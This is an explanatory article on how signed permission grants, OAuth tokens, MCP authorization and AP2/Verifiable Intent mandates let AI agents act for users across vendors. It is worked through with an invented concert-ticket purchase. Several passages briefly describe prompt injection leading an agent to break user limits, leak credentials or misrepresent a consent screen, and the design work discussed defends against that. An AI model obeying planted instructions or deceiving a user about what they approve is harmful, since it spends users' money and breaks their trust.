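# Signed permission grants for AI agents that act across vendors

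## What is a signed grant, and what would make one portable?

A signed grant is a machine-readable permission that carries a digital signature. It states who may do what, for whom, and within which limits. An AI agent shows the grant to an online service, which checks it before letting the agent buy, book, read or change anything. Grants matter mostly when the agent and the service come from different companies. A company that runs both can check its own records of what the customer allowed, but a shop that has never dealt with the agent's maker has no such records, so it needs something it can check for itself.

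*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, uses "agent" to mean software in which a language model makes decisions and then acts on them in outside systems. A conventional program gets its instructions through clicks and form fields, which leave a clear record of what the user agreed to. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread with a one-line request on top, and has to infer how much authority the request gives it.

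The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The issuer signs the grant and may be the principal, a server acting for the principal, or the agent's provider. The verifier, usually the service that receives the request, checks the grant before allowing the action.

In an invented example, Ana asks an assistant made by vendor A to buy one ticket for a particular concert from seller B or seller C, for at most $150 in total, before Friday at 18:00. Ana is the principal. The issuer could be Ana herself, signing with a key on her phone, or vendor A, signing for her. The verifier is whichever seller the assistant approaches. The price ceiling, the deadline, the single ticket and the two permitted sellers are constraints, meaning limits written into the grant.

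### Why a password or an API key is not enough

The quickest way for Ana to get her ticket is to give the assistant her password for seller B's website, where her card is already on file. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents personal and work credentials as a pattern that has quickly become common. The post draws on public comments that NIST received after Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) circulated a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February.

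Shared passwords were a problem long before language models, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives this as the reason for OAuth, the family of web standards by which a service issues an application a limited token to act for a user. An application that holds the user's password can reach far more of the account than its job requires, and the user can't set a date for its access to end. The user also can't cut off one application without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes the password. In Ana's case, the assistant could buy six tickets at $400 each on Saturday, and seller B would see nothing wrong. Her limits exist only in the prompt, so they depend on the model obeying them, and an attacker can get it to disobey by planting instructions in a web page.

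An API key, a secret string that a program sends to a service in place of a password, is little better. These keys give broad access with no finer limits and don't prove identity, according to NIST, and they are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

An assistant with Ana's password also creates a problem for the seller, because it looks like Ana. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that websites can't tell browsing agents from people by internet address and browser identification, partly because many agents run on ordinary Chromium-based browsers, and that some agents don't identify themselves at all. Websites can learn more from a visitor's behaviour. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots. On its controlled benchmark, one detector classified 39.1% of real AI agents as human, and another 34.5%. Once the detectors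 had a separate category for agents, they identified agents without error in all 30 runs. But the signal they relied on came from browser automation, so it may not carry over to agents that work some other way. Even a perfect detector would show seller B only that software is driving the browser, not whose software it is or what Ana has allowed.

### The early case for authenticated delegation

In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues set out an alternative in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They define authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system so that a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions. One of their examples, a user who wants a flight, is close to Ana's. They would rather have the user authorise the agent at particular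 booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit, than paste card details into the prompt and ask the agent to respect a budget.

They object that existing controls work on one side only. An agent's provider can block certain websites or actions, but the service at the other end receives no notice of the restriction. They imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can, and opens the full record, including a video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it produces a diagnosis without it and adds a standard caveat that everyone overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

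The design builds on OpenID Connect, a login layer on top of OAuth. The user's login provider vouches for the user in one token, and another token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both. It can state the agent's goal and the limits on its scope. It should also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the grant has been revoked (withdrawn before it expires). Any service that trusts the login provider can check all three tokens. The delegation token is a signed grant issued by the principal.

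South and colleagues also connect the proposal to agency law, which governs when a principal is responsible for an agent's acts. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorized to perform, even if the principal never authorized them. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to software, but a seller that can verify a grant has less need to rely on the appearance of authority.

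They acknowledge that when the limits apply at somebody else's service, that service may have to enforce them, and its reliability becomes "a critical point of failure". They also left it to later work to evaluate how robustly a language model translates a plain-language instruction into formal limits. By late 2026, the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) placed authenticated delegation beside several other approaches, including credentials for single invocations and designs in which an intermediary holds the passwords and the agent never sees them.

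### What a signature and a hash establish

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, describes the procedure. The signer keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. Software combines the text of the grant with the private key to produce a string of bits, which is the signature. The verifier then runs a different calculation on the text, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. If someone has changed $150 to $1,500 since the grant was signed, the check fails. The approved algorithms are designed to stop anyone without the private key from producing a valid signature for the altered text.

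The calculation usually starts with a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a digest of fixed length. It is computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest, or an input that yields a digest chosen beforehand. A digest can therefore stand in for a whole document. A grant can contain the digest of one exact order, say a seat in row 14 from seller B for $138 with fees. The seller recomputes the digest from the order it is about to fill and compares the two. A grant tied to one action is called a per-action grant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a similar method, and *Provable Authority* (2026) describes AP2's signed mandates as user authorisation bound to the transaction's contents by hash.

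A valid signature doesn't hide the grant's contents, so anyone who intercepts Ana's grant can read it; one of the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry expressly excludes confidentiality. The signature also doesn't show who owns the key. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The verifier therefore needs outside assurance that the public key belongs to Ana or to vendor A. Often this is a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted party that ties a key to its owner. If vendor A generates Ana's keys for her, everyone involved must also trust vendor A not to sign in her name. Finally, a signature can't show that the grant says what Ana wanted, because it would still be valid if the assistant misread her and wrote $1,500 before she or vendor A signed.

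### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

A signature protects a grant against alteration, but a thief can use the grant unaltered. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The specification warns of replay, where an attacker presents a token that has already been used, and of redirection, where an attacker takes a token meant for one service to another that wrongly accepts it. Ana's grant makes redirection easier because it names both sellers. If it were a bearer token, a dishonest employee at seller B could copy it and use it at seller C, which would have no reason to reject it.

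The remedy is proof of possession, a demonstration that the presenter of a credential holds the private key to which the credential is bound. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a proposed internet standard, specify one way to do it:

1. The application makes a key pair and sends the public key, with a signed proof, when it asks for a token.
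2. The server that issues the token binds it to that public key.
3. For each request the application signs a fresh proof, which covers the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The receiving service checks that the key behind the proof matches the key bound to the token, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

A stolen token is then useless without the private key. Malicious code running inside the application can still use the key without extracting it, a threat Fett and colleagues treat as out of scope. They also caution that a valid proof is not enough to justify access. In its basic form, the proof covers the address of the request but not its contents, so seller B could confirm that the right program is calling but would have to read the grant to learn whether the order costs $140 or $400.

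### Two kinds of move

People use "portable" for two rather different things, and Ana's ticket can show both.

In one, the grant travels to a service outside the issuer's platform. Vendor A's assistant takes Ana's permission to seller B, a company that neither issued the grant nor belongs to vendor A. If vendor A owned the ticket shop, it could enforce the $150 ceiling through platform-level governance, using its own accounts and checks, and no grant would need to leave its platform. South similarly says that existing OAuth frameworks work well for agents inside a single trust domain, such as one company's systems, but may fall short when agents cross domains.

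In the other, the service stays the same and the agent changes. Suppose that on Wednesday, with the ticket still unbought, Ana switches from vendor A's assistant to vendor D's. Since her wishes haven't changed, she might reasonably expect the permission to carry over, as a phone number does when a customer changes network. But proof of possession prevents this. Neither a thief nor vendor D's assistant can use a grant bound to the key of vendor A's assistant, because neither has that key. A bearer token would work for vendor D's assistant, but also for anyone else who got hold of it.

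So a grant can work for one kind of move and fail for the other. Even if every ticket seller accepted the grant's format, Ana could still be locked to the assistant she started with.

### Four conditions for portability

For a grant to work away from home, four things have to be true.

1. The verifier can check the signature. Seller B, with no link to vendor A, can establish that the grant is intact and came from the holder of a particular key.
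2. The limits keep their meaning. Vendor A and seller B must agree on whether "$150 in total" includes a booking fee that appears at the last step, and on whose clock says 18:00.
3. Cumulative limits and revocation still hold. Ana wants one ticket, not one from each seller, and if she calls the purchase off on Thursday, both sellers need to know.
4. The service agrees to honour the grant. Seller C may find everything in order and still prefer not to sell to software.

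Checking the signature is the easiest of these, because seller B can do it alone. The algorithms are public, and the inputs are the grant, the signature and a public key. Once it has the key, the seller doesn't have to call vendor A or know what is happening at seller C. It doesn't have to understand the grant either, because the check doesn't depend on what the grant means. Knowing whose key it is is harder. Certificates are a long-established way to handle that, but someone still has to decide which certificate issuers to trust.

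The other conditions need more than arithmetic. Shared meaning requires prior agreement between companies that may have had no contact. A cumulative limit depends on facts that arise after signing and may be in another company's records. In *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, Madhira (2026) gives the example of an agent authorized to place orders of up to $2,000 each but no more than $50,000 in a week. Each order can be within its limit while the weekly total exceeds $50,000. The preprint uses two constructed business scenarios, insurance claims and aerospace supply chains, rather than measurements. Madhira argues that existing systems can help establish across company lines which program is making a request, but don't by themselves convey bounded authority that independent parties will interpret the same way. A signature also can't supply the seller's consent, which is a business decision.

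## How do platforms authorise agents, and where does their control end?

Under platform-level governance, one company knows which agents exist, sets the rules for them, and can put a checkpoint in front of every system they use. South gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to query the customer database, update a project tracker and search the internal knowledge base. All three systems use the same company login, and the same administrators manage access to them.

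### Control inside one platform

An administrator first registers the agent and records who is responsible for it. South describes experimental work to extend SCIM, a standard that companies use to open and close staff accounts automatically, so that an agent gets an entry with its own owner and group memberships. Deleting the entry should remove the agent from every connected system, much as happens when an employee leaves. Commercial identity products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta AIM aim to let companies discover, approve and audit agents through workflows like the ones they use for people.

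The agent then needs a way to prove which agent it is. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., July 2026 draft) treats the agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software with its own identity. In the draft, each agent has exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The platform renews the credential automatically. Before issuing one, it can check where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its software. The language model must never have access to the credentials, because planted instructions could get it to disclose them.

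Policy, the rules on what the agent may do, comes next. South imagines an agent that manages an advertising budget and is told to shift money towards the adverts that get the most clicks. It could make hundreds of changes in seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon be approving them without reading. South recommends setting rules in advance, such as a budget limit and a list of approved targets, and having the system that receives the requests enforce them.

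A gateway checks each call against those rules. It intercepts the agent's request and queries a separate service that decides whether to allow it, so a security team can change the policy without changing the applications behind the gateway. The gateway can also replace the agent's credential with the plain API key that an older system requires.

Finally, the platform logs the call. South found that logs often recorded an agent's action as the user's own. Kasselman and colleagues would require each entry to identify both the agent and the user it acts for, along with the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time.

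Because every call goes through the gateway, the company can keep a running total of what an agent has spent, change the rules halfway through a task, or cut the agent off at once, all of which are awkward to do with a signed document. Many companies don't yet have this much control. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the API management vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of their deployed agents. Gravitee sells tools for this problem, so its figures are best read as a rough indication.

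The platform can vouch for an agent because it can inspect the machines the agent runs on, but seller B can't inspect vendor A's machines. South concludes that identities based on this kind of inspection don't naturally extend to organisations that share no infrastructure. In October 2025, the vendors' agent identity systems also worked with one another only to a limited extent. Once an order has left vendor A's gateway, only seller B's own checks apply to it.

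### What happens when Ana connects her account

OAuth is the usual way across that boundary. Suppose Ana links vendor A's assistant to her account at seller B. For a case like this, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OAuth flow called the authorisation code grant:

1. The assistant opens seller B's authorisation page in Ana's browser and asks for a scope, which is a named kind of access such as "place orders".
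2. Ana logs in to seller B and approves the request. Her password goes only to seller B.
3. Seller B's authorisation server, the component that issues its tokens, sends a code back to the assistant through the browser.
4. The assistant proves its own identity to that server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and seller B checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the requested action.

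The token identifies both Ana and the assistant, along with the service it is for and the scope. Seller B can issue it as a signed document or as a meaningless string that it looks up in its own records. Either works because seller B issues and checks the token itself.

This solves the password problem, but the token isn't portable. Seller C has no reason to accept it, so Ana has to repeat the steps there. A scope like "place orders" doesn't include a price, so her $150 limit applies at seller B only if seller B has built a way to record it.

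### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely adopted standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers tools and carries out calls to them. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a specification dated 28 July, sets out how to use OAuth when the application connects to the server over the web. Authorisation remains optional under the protocol.

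With MCP, an assistant can find out how to request access to a service it has never used. When it calls seller B's MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and returns the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server. The assistant fetches the authorisation server's details and identifies itself, and Ana approves access in her browser as before. Vendor A and seller B don't have to arrange anything in advance, though seller B can still refuse the assistant access.

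The assistant can identify itself by giving a web address where vendor A publishes a description of it. An older method let any program register itself and receive credentials immediately. South had warned that this created many anonymous clients with no accountable developer, and the July revision keeps that method only for compatibility with older systems.

The assistant must specify which server it wants a token for, and every server must reject tokens issued for a different one. A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. These rules prevent a token issued for seller B from being used at seller C. A thief who stole Ana's token for seller B could still use it there, because clients send it as an ordinary bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

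The assistant's registration is also tied to one authorisation server. According to its list of changes, the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to store their credentials separately for each authorisation server, never reuse them with another, and register again if the server changes.

Permissions can grow during a task. If Ana's assistant has a token for reading event listings and tries to place an order, the server can refuse the call and specify the extra scope required. The assistant then asks Ana to approve it. The required scope can depend on the details of the request, so seller B could require a special scope for orders above $100. But that rule would be seller B's own, and seller C might have a different rule or none.

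### When an employer vouches for the user

An employee may need a dozen services, and approving each connection separately is tedious. On 18 June 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced that an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization was stable. With this extension, the employer's identity provider, the service staff use to log in, decides who may connect to what. The extension uses the identity-assertion grant, which Okta offers as Cross App Access.

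Suppose Ana's employer wants its staff to use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, with Atlassian's project-management tools. Ana logs in to Claude through the employer's identity provider, and Claude requests a signed statement for Atlassian from the provider. The provider checks her groups, her role and any other conditions the administrator has set before it signs. Claude presents the statement to Atlassian's authorisation server, which validates it and issues an access token without showing Ana a consent screen.

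Ana's identity carries over from one company to another, but the permission that Atlassian's tools act on is new. Atlassian explains that it issues its own scoped tokens after validating the statement. It controls what its scopes mean and can refuse the request. The employer also has some say over the permission, because the identity provider decides the scope of the connection as well. The employer gets one place to manage access and one record of who can connect to what.

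The employer's control is fairly coarse. InfoQ (2026) reports that the identity provider's role ends once the client has its token, and that the provider doesn't inspect the traffic afterwards. If Ana has permission to edit project pages, the provider can't detect whether her assistant is correcting one page or overwriting three hundred, so the employer needs other controls for that.

The grant also wouldn't help Ana buy her concert ticket. Kasselman and colleagues say it suits cases where all the authorisation servers trust the same identity provider, typically when a business uses several online services. As a private customer, Ana has no identity provider that sellers B and C have both agreed to trust for this purpose.

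In 2026 the grant was in early use. Okta was the first identity provider to support the MCP extension. Anthropic, in *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, calls its own version the first implementation, and Microsoft has added support to its Visual Studio Code editor. The MCP maintainers list Asana, Canva, Figma and Linear among the services that accept the grant. They also list Atlassian, which describes the feature as a private beta in an undated post. In another undated post, the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says Okta's Cross App Access is in early access and calls the grant a draft specification. The "stable" label therefore applies to the MCP extension, while the grant specification it builds on may still change.

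### The case for existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, Okta, OpenAI and three identity and security firms, would build agent authorisation from components like these. Two of them, Aaron Parecki and Brian Campbell, also co-wrote the identity-assertion draft. The group therefore knows the technology well and has an interest in its adoption. Their document is version 03 of an individual, informational draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It expires on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it.

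They complain that people working on agents keep inventing mechanisms that already exist. They expect this to produce incompatible systems and waste effort on problems that identity engineers have spent decades on. An agent is software that calls a service on someone's behalf, which is what OAuth was made for. Services already run authorisation servers and check tokens, so they could accept agents without adding support for a new kind of document.

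Under the draft, a click in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorisation. If Vendor A's assistant showed Ana a button marked "Buy for $138?" and told Seller B that she clicked it, Seller B would have no other evidence of her approval. The assistant must tie the click to a grant from the authorisation server, which could, for instance, send a notification to Ana's phone and wait for her answer there.

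The draft recommends transaction tokens to narrow what a token permits. A large service often consists of many small programs that call one another, and an access token passed among them could leak into a log. The service can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived one tied to a single transaction, including the amount. Someone who steals the short-lived token can't use it for a larger purchase. A transaction token resembles a per-action grant, but it circulates inside the receiving service, and Ana doesn't sign it.

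Issuing permission afresh also avoids some of the problems with a grant that travels between vendors. Seller B never has to work out what vendor A meant by "in total", because every token it accepts uses seller B's own scopes. Seller B can also cancel a token without asking vendor A. The drawback is that Ana's permission has to be issued again at every service.

### What the existing standards leave open

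Kasselman and colleagues leave some of the hardest work out of scope, including how to turn a plain-language task into a list of required permissions. They also leave out a format for policies, which they consider too specific to each organisation to standardise in this document. Two companies could therefore follow the draft in full and still have no common way to write down Ana's $150 limit. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol for approval by phone fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation midway through a task.

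South's white paper, from nine months earlier, gives an example that is even harder for this approach to handle. A financial adviser agent has to gather a user's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider has authority across all three, and the agent must prove to the investment platform that the user authorised it elsewhere. South and Kasselman et al. both point to identity chaining, in which one authorisation server issues a signed grant and a second server, which must have a reason to trust the first, exchanges it for its own token.

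South also describes a chief financial officer who uses an agent to answer questions in a group chat. The agent has the officer's access to salary data, which the other members of the chat lack. OAuth lets an agent act for one person but has no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the chat may see. Controls attached to seller B's API also don't apply to an agent that clicks through seller B's ordinary website, because that agent never requests a token.

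Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their report reviews about 80 sources and doesn't test any of the systems. They accept that OAuth works well for a single step from user to agent, but find that at a company boundary the receiving service typically has no prior reason to trust the outside identity provider and no shared way to interpret the scopes in its tokens. The identity-assertion grant deals with the trust problem where companies have agreed on a provider, and avoids the scope problem by issuing a new token. Companies with no such agreement can't use either remedy.

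They also list weaknesses in MCP. An agent that gets access to a server can reach every tool on it, and anyone who breaks into that server gains the combined permissions of all its tools. The first point is now too strong as a criticism of the protocol, because the July revision lets a server demand a different scope for a particular call, although nothing requires it to divide its tools up that way. A further weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a tool call has no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. Ana's token shows that she once approved a kind of access, but seller B can't tell from it whether she wanted this order.

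One of their criticisms is out of date. They faulted the first version of the Kasselman draft because its security section still read "TODO Security". Version 03 has a short security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards the draft combines, and doesn't analyse how an attacker might exploit the combination.

### The OAuth working group in autumn 2026

Changes to OAuth go through the IETF's OAuth working group, which has had trouble keeping up. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a co-author of South's white paper, asked at a meeting on 1 June how the group should decide which AI drafts to take up, since there were too many for one person to read. In August, Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) gave one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the group.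 In the company's view, much of the wider identity work concerned how people and their agents can use third-party services across trust boundaries.

In September the group held a series of online meetings, with more planned for October. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes the underlying question as whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less direct human involvement. The meeting on 14 September covered an alternative to DPoP for proof of possession. It would use HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

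Unlike a basic DPoP proof, an HTTP message signature can include a digest of the request's contents. If the final rules required that, seller B could confirm that Ana's assistant had sent this exact order and that nobody had changed the price on the way. Seller B still couldn't tell whether Ana had agreed to the price. Flanagan cautions that the proposals before the group differ in maturity and that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

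Karl McGuinness, another co-author of the identity-assertion draft, argues in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (2026) that OAuth can express authority but not the lasting task that the authority serves. Under his June proposal, the user approves a record of the requested task, and each token carries a reference to it. Ana's record could describe one ticket for one concert, and a token issued months later for another purchase would have no record to refer to. The profile does not cover checking each purchase against the record, which McGuinness assigns to a companion document.

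## How does a grant for a single action work, and how does it differ from platform control?

A per-action grant gives seller B evidence that Ana authorised this particular order, which an OAuth token can't do. One detailed example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, for standardisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes an early version, and its worked examples are timestamped April 2026. The sample programs in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* imitate payment companies, so developers can run through a purchase without moving money.

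### Five roles and a consent screen

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, assembles the order and completes the purchase. For Ana, this is vendor A's assistant.
- The merchant, here seller B, sets the price and provides the checkout.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment. It could be Ana's digital wallet.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the seller.
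- The trusted surface is the screen on which Ana reads a mandate, AP2's name for a signed grant, and approves it.

One company can fill several roles. Vendor A could run the assistant and the consent screen, and also store Ana's card.

The trusted surface must run on deterministic code and may not be run by a language model. That code has to display the mandate, confirm that Ana is the person approving it (with a fingerprint, for example) and get it signed. AP2's threat model assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the use of planted instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including Ana's own. An assistant that controlled the screen could show her $150 while she signed for $1,500. Checks on mandates must also run in deterministic code, even if the seller uses a language model to talk to the assistant.

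The assistant still writes the text on the screen, and the protocol doesn't cover how the assistant turns Ana's request into that text. If the assistant misreads her request as one for two tickets, the screen will show two tickets, and Ana has to catch the mistake before she approves.

### What Ana signs

A mandate is either a checkout mandate, which specifies for the seller what the agent may buy, or a payment mandate, which specifies for the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor how the agent may pay. Both types can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits. AP2's *Glossary* defines a closed mandate as one that applies to a particular action, so only closed mandates are per-action grants.

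Ana doesn't want to sit waiting for tickets, so she signs an open mandate of each type. Her payment mandate, simplified, could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 15000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Seller B", "Seller C"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
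  ],
  "cnf": "public key of Ana's assistant",
  "exp": 1792173600
}
```

The first field gives the type of mandate and the version of its format. Verifiers must match it exactly so that they don't read a future format by the old rules. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 15000 is the $150 limit, but one example in its documentation gives 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 150 for Ana would have set a limit of $1.50.

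The reference ties the payment to Ana's open checkout mandate, so the assistant can't pay for something unrelated. The `cnf` field holds the assistant's public key, so using the mandate requires proof of possession of the matching private key. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:00 UTC on Friday 16 October 2026. The protocol recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish the task.

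Ana's checkout mandate has the same key and expiry but different limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit, a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The item list uses identifiers, often the seller's stock codes, so if the two sellers number their tickets differently, Ana's mandate needs entries for both. Neither list covers price, so Seller B checks that the order is for one acceptable ticket and leaves the $150 ceiling to the companies handling the payment.

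Either Ana's wallet or vendor A can sign to show that she approved. The wallet signs with a key backed by a credential from an issuer such as her bank. Vendor A signs after she approves, and it must make sure that the assistant can't reach the signing key or use it without the consent screen.

### From the limits to a ticket

With Ana away from her phone, AP2 calls the rest of the purchase "human not present". The whole sequence runs as follows:

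1. The assistant drafts the two open mandates. The trusted surface shows them to Ana, gets her approval, and returns the signed versions to the assistant.
2. The assistant finds a seat in row 14 at seller B for $138 with fees. Seller B draws up a checkout listing the ticket and the price, and signs it.
3. The assistant hashes the signed checkout and puts the digest in two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. It signs both with its own private key. Each also includes a hash that links it to the matching open mandate.
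4. The assistant sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them, possibly together with the card network. If they pass, the provider returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and both checkout mandates to seller B, which runs its own checks and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token and the payment mandates belong to this checkout.
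7. Seller B signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. The assistant receives both, and the credential provider and the network receive the payment receipt.

Both closed mandates contain the digest of the same checkout, so a thief can't attach Ana's payment mandate to another order. If seller B raised the price to $148 after step 2, its new checkout would have a different digest, so the assistant would need new closed mandates.

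In step 3 the assistant, not Ana, signs for the exact ticket. She has never seen the seat in row 14. The documents can later show that the assistant stayed within her limits, but not that she would have picked that seat.

The language model doesn't have to control the private key used in that step. AP2 suggests putting deterministic code in front of the key to inspect each closed mandate before it is signed. The same code can stop the assistant from using one open mandate for two purchases.

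### The verifier's checks

When the checkout mandates arrive, seller B works through these steps:

1. Check the signature on the open mandate, using a key that it trusts to speak for Ana, and check that the mandate hasn't expired.
2. Check the signature on the closed mandate against the assistant's key in the open one, and check the hash that links the two.
3. Confirm that any value Ana had already fixed in the open mandate is unchanged in the closed one.
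4. Hash the latest signed checkout and compare the result with the digest in the closed mandate.
5. Test the order against every limit. If seller B doesn't recognise a type of limit, that limit counts as failed.
6. Return a signed receipt with an order number if everything passes, or an error code if anything fails.

Step 5 is simple for one ticket but harder when a mandate asks for several items with overlapping alternatives. Suppose Ana wanted two tickets, one in either the stalls or the balcony and the other only in the balcony. A basket with one ticket for each section should pass, but a poorly designed program could assign the balcony seat to the first request, leaving nothing for the second. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network. Each request is linked to the items that could satisfy it, and the quantities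 limit the flow along each path. The order passes if the maximum flow equals both the number of items the mandate requires and the number in the basket, so orders with missing or extra items fail.

The credential provider and any card network involved check the signatures, links and fixed values of the payment mandates in the same way. They then check whether $138 is within the ceiling, whether Ana permitted this payee, and whether the payment refers to the right checkout mandate.

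A bad signature ends the attempt. A limit that the seller can't evaluate produces a different error, and Ana can then be asked to approve the exact order. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has no limit type for distance from a stage. Somebody could define one and specify how to evaluate it, but a seller that hadn't implemented it would have to reject the mandate or ask the buyer. The assistant could instead list acceptable seats by identifier, if the seller had already published them.

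### When Ana approves the ticket herself

If Ana is available at the moment of purchase, the assistant first gets the signed checkout from seller B. The trusted surface then shows Ana the seat in row 14 and the $138 price, and her approval produces closed mandates. She needs no open mandates, so the verifiers have no limits to interpret. They check the link to the checkout and a signature from Ana or vendor A.

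This gives better evidence of what Ana wanted, since she saw the ticket, but she has to respond whenever one comes up for sale. According to AP2, a conventional online checkout can often replace this mode, with the seller communicating directly with the trusted surface. The case for mandates is therefore stronger for purchases Ana isn't there to approve.

### What each verifier sees

Ana's mandates name both sellers, but seller B doesn't need to know that she would also buy from seller C. Selective disclosure lets the assistant hide the second name without breaking the signature. AP2 uses a format called SD-JWT for this:

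1. The software preparing the mandate adds a random value, called a salt, to each item that the assistant might later need to hide. It hashes the two together.
2. The signed mandate contains the digests in place of the items. The assistant keeps the items and their salts separately.
3. When it deals with seller B, the assistant sends the mandate and reveals only the item and salt for seller B.
4. Seller B hashes them and finds the same digest in the signed mandate, which proves that Ana's list included it.

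The entry for seller C remains an unreadable digest. Without the salt, seller B could hash the names of its competitors and look for a match. The trusted surface can also add decoy digests, which make it harder to tell how many sellers are on the list.

AP2 requires the assistant to reveal only what a verifier needs to evaluate the closed mandate. Separating the checkout and payment mandates also limits what each party sees. The credential provider sees the amount, the payee and a digest of the order, but doesn't need to see which seat Ana bought. Seller B sees the seat but not her $150 ceiling, so it can't set its price to match.

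Seller B may learn the ceiling if it processes its own payments, which the protocol allows. In AP2's example flow, the processor receives the payment mandates, and the assistant can't hide the maximum amount in them. Seller B has already signed the $138 price by then, but it could remember Ana's budget for her next order.

The basic format is fairly mature. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), an August draft, explains that it already supports proof of possession. AP2 also needs an extension called Delegate SD-JWT, because the assistant's signature has to add a new mandate to the one Ana approved. AP2's own reference list describes this extension as an individual draft, so the link between Ana's limits and the assistant's purchase depends on one of the least settled parts of the design.

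### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed a closely related format with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it in March and said that Mastercard would build it into its Agent Pay service in the coming months. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification, version 0.1, and describes up to three layers of signed credentials:

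1. A credential provider signs a credential for Ana that identifies her and her card and contains the public key of her device. It lasts about a year.
2. Ana's device signs her limits and the assistant's public key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. If she approves an exact purchase instead, it lasts about 15 minutes and needs no third layer.
3. The assistant signs the final payment details for the card network and the final checkout for the seller. These last about five minutes.

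The first layer is Verifiable Intent's main addition to AP2. In AP2, a verifier may have only vendor A's assurance that Ana approved, whereas in Verifiable Intent the chain starts with a credential provider and passes through a key on Ana's device. The final layer also expires quickly, which leaves a thief little time to use a stolen approval.

Software must enforce the format's limits, such as the amount and the seller, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size only provide context. If Ana's request for a quiet part of the hall goes into a description, no verifier has to reject a seat beside the speakers. According to an individual draft at the IETF, the existing limits can describe only the transaction itself, not outside conditions such as whether a venue is open. The draft proposes a new family of limits for such conditions.

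Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates a purchase and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves what the user approved, but the two overlap more than this suggests. AP2 v0.2 also defines its own signed evidence, and in both systems the user approves limits and the agent signs the final transaction.

### How the Universal Commerce Protocol carries mandates

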